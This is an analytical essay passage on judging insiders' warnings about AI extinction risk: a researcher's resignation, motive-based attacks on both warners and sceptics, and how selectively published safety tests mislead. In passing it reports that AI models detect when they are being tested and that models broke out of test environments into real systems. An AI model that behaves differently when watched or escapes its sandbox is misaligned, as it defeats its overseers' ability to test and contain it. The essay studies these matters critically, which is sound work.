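Anthropic's official reply was more guarded. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though he was not eminent and his message was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same, and thought the difference was the message's reach and the politics of the moment. A reporter for Fortune (2026), whose friend on the arts and culture beat had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse",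 partly attributed the response to Coxon's "authoritative confidence" and Hubinger's quick agreement. Confidence is a poor guide for such a friend, since people can be confident and wrong. Hubinger's agreement is better evidence, though more for some of Coxon's claims than for others.

### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks mixed reports of things they could observe with predictions of things that nobody has observed.

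| Claim | Who made it | Could the speaker observe it? | How others might check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe their work could kill everyone | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Yes, in themselves and close colleagues | An anonymous survey of staff |
| AI models know when someone is testing them | Coxon | Largely, from how they behave in tests | Tests by other researchers |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Yes, since planning it is his job | Anthropic's internal documents |
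| Pressure to race leads companies to cut corners | Coxon | The pressure, but not the future conduct | Audits of what companies do |
| AI has a chance above 10% of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger | No | Nothing could confirm it beforehand |

Outsiders have argued since 2023 over whether people at AI companies mean what they say about extinction. Coxon was well placed to answer, and Hubinger and Marks said his answer was true of them too. It is much less clear how many of their colleagues agree. Hubinger wrote "we", and Marks described a trend across the whole staff, but they and Coxon are only three people among thousands. Hubinger also supported a weaker claim than Coxon's. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, was about four years away at most.

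Coxon had less to report about the companies' conduct than his opening line suggests. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at work justify pushing ahead.

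A typical whistleblower reports something hidden, such as a factory's falsified inspections. Coxon objected to the companies racing at all, which they were doing openly. Readers can judge whether that is responsible without his testimony, and need it only to learn what the race felt like from inside. He spent about four months at Anthropic and much longer at OpenAI, so his account of attitudes at OpenAI deserves more weight, although Hubinger and Marks were in no position to confirm it.

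Readers don't need to trust Coxon to accept some of the most alarming facts. Earlier that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had embarrassed themselves by announcing, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Nolan reports that Marks pointed to these hacks in his own thread.

Extinction is a forecast, whoever makes it. A figure like Hubinger's has to combine several judgements. Someone might think, for example, that there is a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that the system would pursue goals nobody intended, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop it from killing everyone:

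0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%

A job at Anthropic helps most in estimating the chance that a company builds superintelligence, because employees see unreleased models and training plans. Hubinger's research bears on whether the superintelligence's goals would go wrong. A general or a specialist in epidemics may know as much as he does about whether people could stop it. If such a person persuaded him that the chance of failing to stop it was 10% instead of 50%, his total would fall to 2% without any change in what he had seen at Anthropic.

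Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to one from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is more pessimistic because it covers only ten years. Still, Hubinger had inside access in 2026 and gave roughly the same number as ordinary researchers did four years earlier, so the access may not have contributed much to his estimate.

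Like safety specialists in general, Anthropic's staff are partly self-selected, since the company has always presented itself as the one most worried about AI risk. Public resignations are an even more selective source. A researcher who became less worried over three years in the industry would have had no reason to quit, and newspapers do not report on people who stay in their jobs.

### Speaking against one's interest

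People generally believe a statement more readily if making it harms the speaker. American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they make an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

A warning is stronger evidence of sincere belief when it costs the speaker money, because the cost discourages insincere people more than sincere ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers who believe AI may kill everyone, 300 would say so in public if it cost them nothing. Of 1,000 who don't believe it, perhaps 100 would say so anyway, to get attention or to please their friends. The likelihood ratio for a free warning is then 3 to 1 in favour of sincerity. If the warning cost a great deal of money, perhaps only 20 of the believers and one of the others would still give it. There would be far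 fewer warnings, but the ratio for each would be 20 to 1.

This ratio applies to what the speaker believes, not to whether AI will kill everyone. In the dam example, the engineer had an even chance of being biased by the repair contract, and her warning raised the listener's belief that the dam is unsafe from 10% to 14%. If she turns the contract down and repeats her warning, he can treat her as honest, and his belief rises to 25%. Giving up more would not raise it further, because an honest engineer can still misread a gauge.

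Coxon told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested and become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills contrasted him with researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon may have given up a lot of money, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, but Mills put no figure on Coxon's stake.

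This is a good but incomplete reply to the suspicion, familiar from 2023, that talk of extinction is advertising for AI companies. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, so he stands to gain if frightening the public makes AI companies look more valuable. But he had also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, neither of which would appeal to its investors.

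Coxon's decision to give up shares makes it less likely that he was after money, but it doesn't rule out every other motive. A resignation can make someone famous, earn the admiration of friends, or start a new career, and a person who values these highly may give up shares without much regret. The evidence that Coxon gave up the shares is his own account, which Anthropic could easily have contradicted if it were false.

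Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing, but they took some risk by speaking as they did while their employer was preparing to sell shares. Hubinger said both that Anthropic is trying its best and that it has no plan for the central problem of his own department. An employee has every reason to say the first. The second deserves more weight because he had little reason to say it unless he believed it.

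Anthropic and OpenAI may soon have to repeat some of these warnings. Nolan points out that before going public they must publish prospectuses that disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. A warning in a prospectus would be weak evidence, because lawyers list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't complain later. They might well include extinction even if nobody at the company believed in it.

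### A lawsuit that quotes the companies' leaders

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

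Those warnings are awkward for the companies because their leaders either meant them and knowingly exposed the public to a danger, or didn't mean them and misled the public about their product. The leaders can still answer, as Coxon says Anthropic's staff do, that the danger is real but somebody will build the technology anyway, so a careful company should build it first.

The leaders' statements are good evidence of what they thought, which may matter a great deal in deciding whether the companies behaved unfairly. But the statements are no stronger as evidence for the extinction-risk claim in court than in a newspaper. To show that the leaders were right, the plaintiffs would need someone to explain why, and the other side could then question that explanation.

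### The attacks on Coxon

Critics began to question Coxon's motives almost at once. Most of what he had offered was testimony, so questions about his past and his honesty were legitimate. A defender should also concede that his credential supports what he said about the companies much better than it supports his prediction. But the critics mostly asked instead whether he had formed his opinion independently and whether he would have given the warning even if it were false.

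*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a thread in which the researcher Parker Thayer called Coxon's posts the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the posts in their first minutes, which strongly affect how many people the site shows them to. He added that these people belong to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Two of the funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, have invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk replied that someone had long been laying the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)", and that Coxon's posts were "just the match that lit the fire".

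People who already feared AI would have shared such a post immediately even if nobody had organised them, so the early sharing is hardly evidence of an operation. But these people are connected to one another, which is a good reason not to count each of them as separate support for Coxon. Hubinger and Marks are not fully independent of him either, since they worked at the same company and may have read the same arguments.

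The alleged motive is harder to follow. Ough describes some critics who think the leading companies want regulation because smaller competitors couldn't afford it. Investors in Anthropic could want that. But Thayer thinks the aim is to regulate AI into oblivion, and the investors would lose their money if that happened. Ough reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to help steer a company that promised to be more responsible than OpenAI.

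Coxon had denied part of the charge in advance, writing in his announcement that "this is not a marketing stunt". Musk owns an AI company that competes with the two Coxon accused. His interests conflict, because Coxon's accusation embarrasses his rivals but might also lead to laws that bind him. None of this rules out an organised campaign. But the existence of a campaign would not settle the question about AI, since people also organise campaigns for things that are true, as health ministries do when they hire advertising agencies to promote vaccines.

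A week after the resignation, Ben Goertzel, who hopes to build AGI himself, published a longer and more specific attack, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that newspapers got the story backwards by presenting Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his work. According to Goertzel, Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry with his mind made up and then chose his moment to leave.

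Goertzel makes these allegations about Coxon's past:

- In 2021 he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective-altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel calls it "online gossip at this point" because the records no longer seem to be public.
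- His career matches the advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist organisation that encourages people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

If these allegations are true, they weaken one reason for believing Coxon. A sceptic who joins an AI company and leaves frightened has presumably seen something frightening there. If he was already frightened when he joined, his fear is weaker evidence. It may have come from the same few writers who frightened everyone else in the movement, and he may have noticed at work mainly what confirmed it. Readers who gave Coxon extra credit because they thought he was a convert would no longer have a reason to.

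Goertzel's account doesn't justify treating Coxon's warning as evidence that AI is safe, because nothing in it suggests that he was more likely to warn people if AI were safe. Coxon also had plenty of chances to change his mind during three years inside two companies, and the fact that he didn't is at least weak evidence that he saw nothing very reassuring. A scholarship of about $20,000 is a poor explanation for his behaviour four years later, especially if he gave up shares that may have been worth far more. The resemblance between his career and 80,000 Hours' advice doesn't explain much either, since many people take jobs at AI companies for the interesting work and high pay.

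Goertzel concedes that Coxon is "the real thing technically", with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad and a mathematics degree from Cambridge, and that his fear "seems heartfelt". He infers that Coxon timed the resignation for effect, but doesn't document it. He also reports that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do work "in that vein" of the AI Futures Project, the group that publishes dated predictions about AI. That disclosure rebuts the charge of a hidden agenda about his future plans, but not the complaint that he left his past out of the story. Readers would have been better off knowing about a scholarship from an investor in the company he was accusing, just as they deserved to know who had invested in Fei-Fei Li's start-up.

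Goertzel has a stake in the argument, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and would suffer if the public decided that nobody should. But he names an institution, a foundation and an amount, which anyone with access to the records can check without trusting him.

Later in September Pirate Wires, which had reported on Dan Hendrycks's company during the fight over SB 1047, alleged that a public relations firm had been working on Coxon's publicity. Coxon had denied having outside help. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, published on the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) contrasted his denial with the new reporting.

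The firm and the denial raise separate problems. A publicist can help a warning reach more people, but 100 million readers were never evidence that it was true. Companies employ publicists too, and Anthropic's reply to Coxon came from a spokesperson. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report his comments, and he expanded on them in his thread. Talking to a newspaper is not the same as hiring a firm, but it already showed some planning.

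A false denial would matter more, because it would mean that Coxon had knowingly misled people. Whether it was false depends on what he denied and when the firm started work. If he wrote and posted the thread alone and accepted help only once the interview requests arrived, a denial about the thread would be true. If he lied, readers should put less trust in claims that only he can vouch for, such as those about the mood among OpenAI's staff. They would have no reason to change their view of what Hubinger believes, because Hubinger told them himself.

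### Builders as experts on consequences

The science writer Philip Ball raised a different objection, which does not rely on any allegation about Coxon's past, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the November issue of *Prospect*. He found it odd that a junior researcher had started such a panic, and was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where the claims came from. They had assumed that, because insiders make the technology, "surely they know best". Ball quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

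Like Cantrill's complaint about Hinton, this one is about whether the credential fits the claim. It would apply even if Coxon were entirely honest and had no publicist or friends in effective altruism. Working on pretraining teaches a person how a model's abilities grow with more data and computing power, but not what it would take to kill eight billion people. Ball criticises both the industry's enthusiasts and its pessimists.

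The objection that insiders are not experts on extinction applies to their forecasts but not to their observations. When Coxon describes what his colleagues believe, or when Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, being an insider is the right qualification. A journalist who stopped interviewing insiders because of this objection would lose the best available witnesses to what the companies are doing.

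Ball goes further and treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. His own examples fit this claim badly, because neither Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book appeared in 2014, nor the physicist Stephen Hawking built AI for a living. The companies may well have profited from the story and spread it, but they did not have to invent it. Ball also thinks the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing rather than probabilities. A reader can accept that technology companies encourage the public to see them as geniuses with dangerous secrets, and still want to know whether the probability is 10% or close to nothing.

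His best example is from 9 September, when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked him how he would arrive at such a number, and how much of it depended on things a computer scientist can judge no better than she can.

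## Charges of money and politics against both sides

Parker Thayer joined an argument more than three years old when he called Coxon's posts a well-funded operation. Critics say people warn about AI because they profit from the fear or belong to a political faction. Those who worry about AI answer that many of the critics play down the danger because regulation would cost them money.

### Baptists and bootleggers

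The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that two different groups had supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, were glad to have no legal competition for a day.

Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and free models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. Reformers wanted to break up the largest American banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but he says the law that Congress passed left those banks much larger. His case against the executives comes to this:

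1. Strict rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones.
2. Large companies therefore gain when a frightened public demands strict rules.
3. The heads of some large AI companies say that AI could kill everyone.
4. They say it in order to get the rules.

The first step is often true. Suppose a licence to build AI models costs a company $5 million a year in tests and legal fees. That is less than a tenth of 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $7 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Volunteers who give their model away could not afford it.

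The fourth step needs separate evidence, because an executive can gain from a rule and also believe in the danger it addresses. Even if all four steps are true, they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Alcohol damaged people's livers in the 1920s even though bootleggers profited from Prohibition. Andreessen says in the version of the essay on the a16z website that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

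Andreessen also applied the charge to people who earn far less than a chief executive, writing that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. As an example, he linked to a Stanford report. Alan Jacobs followed the link and found that researchers already employed at Stanford had set out to study AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and had reported both. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, had made a similar charge that spring in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She thought the worst doomers were people for whom panic was "their main career, and their source of income". She also reported that Elon Musk's foundation had supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in 2021, which is useful context for the institute's pause letter. But people often take a job because they already care about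 its subject. If a doctor goes into cancer research after losing a parent to cancer, people don't usually infer from her salary that she exaggerates the disease.

Andrew Ng made the best-known version of the charge in October 2023. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open models, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He had in mind proposals to require developers to get a licence, which he said "would crush innovation". He favoured "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Ng named no company, which makes his claim hard to check. He also runs a fund that starts and invests in AI companies, so he had a financial stake on the other side.

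Hinton replied that his own case was a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", since he had left Google to speak freely. That is a good defense of Hinton, but not of Sam Altman, who still runs OpenAI. LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. In Andreessen's terms, LeCun was calling them Baptists. Hinton and Bengio could agree that their warnings had this effect and still think they should keep warning people, because preventing an extinction would be worth a small risk of helping Google. Whether LeCun's complaint is a reason to keep quiet therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which is what they disagree about.

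### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

The charge came from the White House in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on 14 October, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

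Clark called the attack "perplexing", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a longer reply on the company's website. His most useful point concerned SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

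The law's exemption for start-ups, which anyone can check in the text, counters much of what Sacks said about them. A company trying to crush start-ups with paperwork would be unlikely to ask the state to exempt them. The exemption is weaker evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to burden larger rivals. Anthropic had already published its own safety protocols, so the law would require little new work from it, while a competitor that had never written any would have to start.

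Amodei also argued that hurting start-ups "makes no sense for us", since tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This is less persuasive, because Anthropic could want more start-ups to buy access to Claude and still want fewer to compete with it by training their own models.

The same difficulty arose in a dispute over models that anyone can download. Amodei denied wanting to ban them, according to Capital Brief, and proposed that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should pass mandatory safety tests. The rule would formally treat all developers alike, but, as in the dispute over SB 1047, it might be hardest on developers of open models, who can't recall what they release. A critic could say Anthropic proposed the rule to burden those developers, while someone worried about misuse could say that models that can't be recalled are the best reason to have it. Amodei's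 intentions don't determine which of them is right about the policy. To judge it, a legislator would have to ask what the tests measure, what they cost, and whether a small developer could pass them.

Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply were both almost entirely about Anthropic's intentions and its effect on other companies. Neither gave a reason to think that AI is likely or unlikely to kill anyone.

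### Trump and the effective altruists

By September 2026 Sacks had left the White House but still advised Trump, and the attack had widened from one company to a whole movement. After Coxon resigned, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Trump replied on 14 September with a series of posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped fear of AI with the investigation into his links with Russia and his two impeachments. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

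Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for profit. If Trump was right that strong regulation would ruin the companies, their leaders could not have been seeking it for profit. They may have expected only weak rules that would suit them, as Andreessen would suggest, or they may have meant what they said. Trump's own explanation was that Democrats were stoking the panic.

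His other objection was that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. This is an argument about policy, and it could be correct even if the danger were large, because two countries can each have a good reason to keep racing to build AI that might kill everyone in both.

Officials then named effective altruism as an opponent. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

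For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House at the time. A political adviser to Trump who did not work there wrote in it that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who built the network. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' view that shrimp may suffer and that people should treat them better.

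The adviser's list is almost entirely about values. Someone who cares about shrimp is no more likely than anyone else to misjudge how a neural network behaves. A fair critic could say that effective altruists follow arguments to strange conclusions, and so might accept a weak argument about AI that a more cautious person would reject. But the critic would still have to find the weak step in a particular argument to use this against it. The memo did not directly connect Amodei with the opinions on the list.

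Anthropic's leaders mostly replied by denying that they belonged to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, had told *Wired* in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has said he isn't a member. They have a motive to say so, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and the movement had become a political liability, so the documented connections are more informative than the denials. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding of deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. These ties make it less likely that the Amodeis and the movement formed their worries about AI independently, but they aren't evidence that the worries are wrong.

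*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains why effective altruism makes a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of the movement's members placed themselves on the left, and their average age was about 32. Opponents of regulation could use the movement to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before legislators acted on it. Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans, very few of whom can have been effective altruists, said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

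Critics on the left attack effective altruism for nearly the opposite reason. Officials accuse effective altruists of holding back American business, but in October Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. Both accusations could be partly right, since a large movement attracts people for different reasons. But if one motive explains much of the movement's fear of AI, the other can't explain all of it.

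### People who warn about AI and pay for it

Émile Torres argued in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, that nobody had done more to speed up the race for AGI than the people who say it could kill everyone.

Critics have good examples of people who warned about AI risk but also funded, founded or helped AI companies. Jaan Tallinn calls AGI "by far the biggest risk" of this century, but he invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Shane Legg wrote in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", a year after he co-founded DeepMind to build it. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and announced a new AI company four months later. Yudkowsky co-founded a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010. Hassabis went to the investor Peter Thiel's home afterwards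 and got $1.85 million for DeepMind.

Torres asks why people so afraid of the race are taking part in it. One possible answer, which Andreessen suggested in 2023, is that they aren't afraid. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen's suggestion is much the same as the suspicion that year that the warnings were marketing.

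Torres's less cynical explanation is that many of these people think somebody will build AGI anyway, so it had better be them. Others may accept the gamble. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and otherwise expects AI to cure most diseases, might invest in it while warning about the risk. People who never agreed to that gamble could reasonably be furious with him, but he would not be lying about his beliefs.

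If Tallinn were only advertising his investments, he would not want governments to stop the work that makes them valuable. Yet the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, either of which could have cost him a great deal. It seems more likely that he sincerely believes somebody will build AGI anyway. Musk's motives are less clear. He could say that he would have kept to a pause if everyone else had, but six months without progress at OpenAI would also have helped him, because he was about to start a rival company.

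Yudkowsky is the least inconsistent person on the list. He changed his mind about building superhuman AI rather than holding both opinions at once. By the time of the Singularity Summits he was already warning people about AI, and some of those who heard him decided to build it. Altman joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for getting so many people interested in AGI. His warnings may have backfired, but that doesn't suggest he was insincere.

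An accusation of inconsistency can weaken a person's testimony, more for some people than for others, but it can't refute the extinction-risk claim. Torres compares the people who warn of extinction to a man who drills a hole in a boat and then tells the other passengers that they will drown unless they make him captain. Even in this comparison, the boat does have a hole in it, though the passengers would be foolish to make the man captain.

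Torres concluded that governments should stop listening to these people and "let someone else have the mic". It is reasonable not to put them in charge, but governments should still question them. Tallinn and Legg have watched two of the leading companies from the start, and a government that refused to hear them would lose what they know about how such companies behave.

### The industry behind the sceptics

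Sceptics have faced such charges for nearly as long as those who warn of AI risk. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, asked whether companies might one day promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He compared this with what companies had done over tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals.

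Baum's argument was mainly a forecast. He thought most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest, though some might be political. He expected scepticism to become less honest if large companies came to have profits at stake, and he thought a campaign of doubt would probably succeed, because the subject is uncertain and there were already plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. A company running such a campaign would only have to persuade people that the experts disagreed, which they do, and would not have to prove that AI was safe.

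Companies now have profits at stake, and some of their investors have spent heavily on politics. TIME reported in 2023 that Andreessen's firm, a16z, had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more the following year. The firm has since repeated the charge about Baptists and bootleggers, and says it built its own political programme to "stand up for builders and innovators". Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sit on Trump's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. Sacks has also endorsed a midterm campaign with more than $100 million to spend, partly on punishing candidates who favour stricter rules.

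Their access has affected policy. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's models alarmed the White House enough that it considered inspecting the most advanced systems before release. According to Basu, Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI. Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, answered that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint that those leaders would profit from their own advice.

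Baum expected companies to play down the danger, but by 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the people warning of it, while others in the industry, such as the investor Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, were on the other side. Working in the industry is therefore a poor guide to a person's opinion.

The most detailed attempt to document the charge is by Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group for AI companies. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) covers roughly the two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation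 unnecessary.

He found that all nine existed before Coxon resigned but rose sharply afterward. He traced much of the posting to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen's firm, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and political groups such as Leading the Future. Some heavy posters had no known connection to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed fear of AI as industry hype. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

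He provides good evidence that people with money or power at stake were among the loudest critics. But he can't show how typical they were, because he chose accounts that were pushing the attacks. Suppose 1,000 people criticised the warnings that month and 40 of them had ties to the industry. Those 40 might include 30 of the 50 busiest accounts, since some of them post for a living. Someone who studied only the 50 busiest would find that 60% had ties, even though only 4% of all the critics did.

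The sudden rise is also weak evidence of coordination. Sincere sceptics would have answered posts as widely read as Coxon's even if nobody had organised a response, just as people who feared AI would have shared them. Keyword searches and AI tools can also make mistakes, such as counting a fair question about a group's funding as an attack. To show that the backlash was unusual, Johnston would need to study the accounts supporting Coxon in the same way and compare what share of them had ties to safety organisations. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves suspicion.

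### The same argument in both directions

The charges differ in their villains but have the same steps.

| | Against people who warn | Against sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged interest | Regulation would keep out rivals, and fear brings in grants | Light regulation protects profits and investments |
| What they say | AI could kill everyone | The danger is a hoax |
| Inference | They would say so even if AI were harmless | They would say so even if AI were dangerous |
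| Someone the charge fits badly | Hinton, who gave up his job at Google | Meredith Whittaker, a critic of large technology companies |

Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made much the same argument as Andreessen, though she has little reason to want technology companies left alone. In a post that Business Insider quoted, she called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies use to promote their products.

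People on both sides may also have a financial interest because of what they already believed. A person who thinks AI will do enormous good has a reason to invest in it, and a person who thinks it will kill everyone has a reason to take a job trying to prevent it.

A critic who accepts a charge against one side should accept the same charge against the other wherever the evidence is as good. Critics who question only their opponents' motives can reach almost any conclusion. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief in the extinction-risk claim and hears from six independent speakers who all have money at stake. Three warn of extinction, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and three say there is nothing to fear, each with a ratio of one third. If the reader trusts all six, the statements cancel out and the belief stays at 10%, as it does if the reader ignores all six. But a reader who dismisses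 the sceptics as industry mouthpieces and trusts the others ends at 75%, and one who dismisses the warnings as fear-mongering and trusts the sceptics ends at about 0.4%.

A reader who distrusts everyone with a financial stake can still consider the speakers without one, and the arguments themselves. Those arguments concern, for example, whether developers can predict a system's goals from its training, or whether progress will be slow enough for people to correct mistakes. Raising $1 billion doesn't weaken LeCun's point about gradual progress, nor does Tallinn's purchase of Anthropic shares weaken the argument from instrumental convergence.

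### When a motive matters

Motives do matter when an audience has to rely on someone's word, and disclosing them helps the audience decide how much to trust the speaker. After Sacks attacked Anthropic, the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company as "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) reports that Hoffman said his firm, Greylock, had invested in it, so his readers could discount the praise at once. Curi and Caputo quote an unnamed Democratic donor who called effective altruists' statements about AI safety "bullshit", and note that the donor has invested in an AI company. That is useful, but without the name of the donor or the company, readers can't tell which rules would cost the donor money.

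Motive matters even more when the speaker controls evidence that nobody else can see. An AI company can test a model many times before outsiders have access to it, and then choose which results to publish. Suppose a safe model would pass a certain kind of safety test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time. If the company promises beforehand to run one test and publish the result, a pass favours safety by 0.9 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.8. Now suppose it privately runs five independent tests and publishes a single pass. A safe model would almost certainly provide one, but a dangerous model would also pass at least once about 97% of the time:

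1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

The ratio falls to about 1.03, so the published pass is worth almost nothing. Every word the company published could be true.

A researcher who wants to frighten people could likewise run the five tests and publish only one failure. A failure on a single test announced in advance would have favoured danger by 0.5 to 0.1, a ratio of 5. After five private attempts, a safe model would also have failed at least once about 41% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 2.4. In both cases readers need to know how many tests were run, and they have good reason to ask when someone has a motive to hide some of them.

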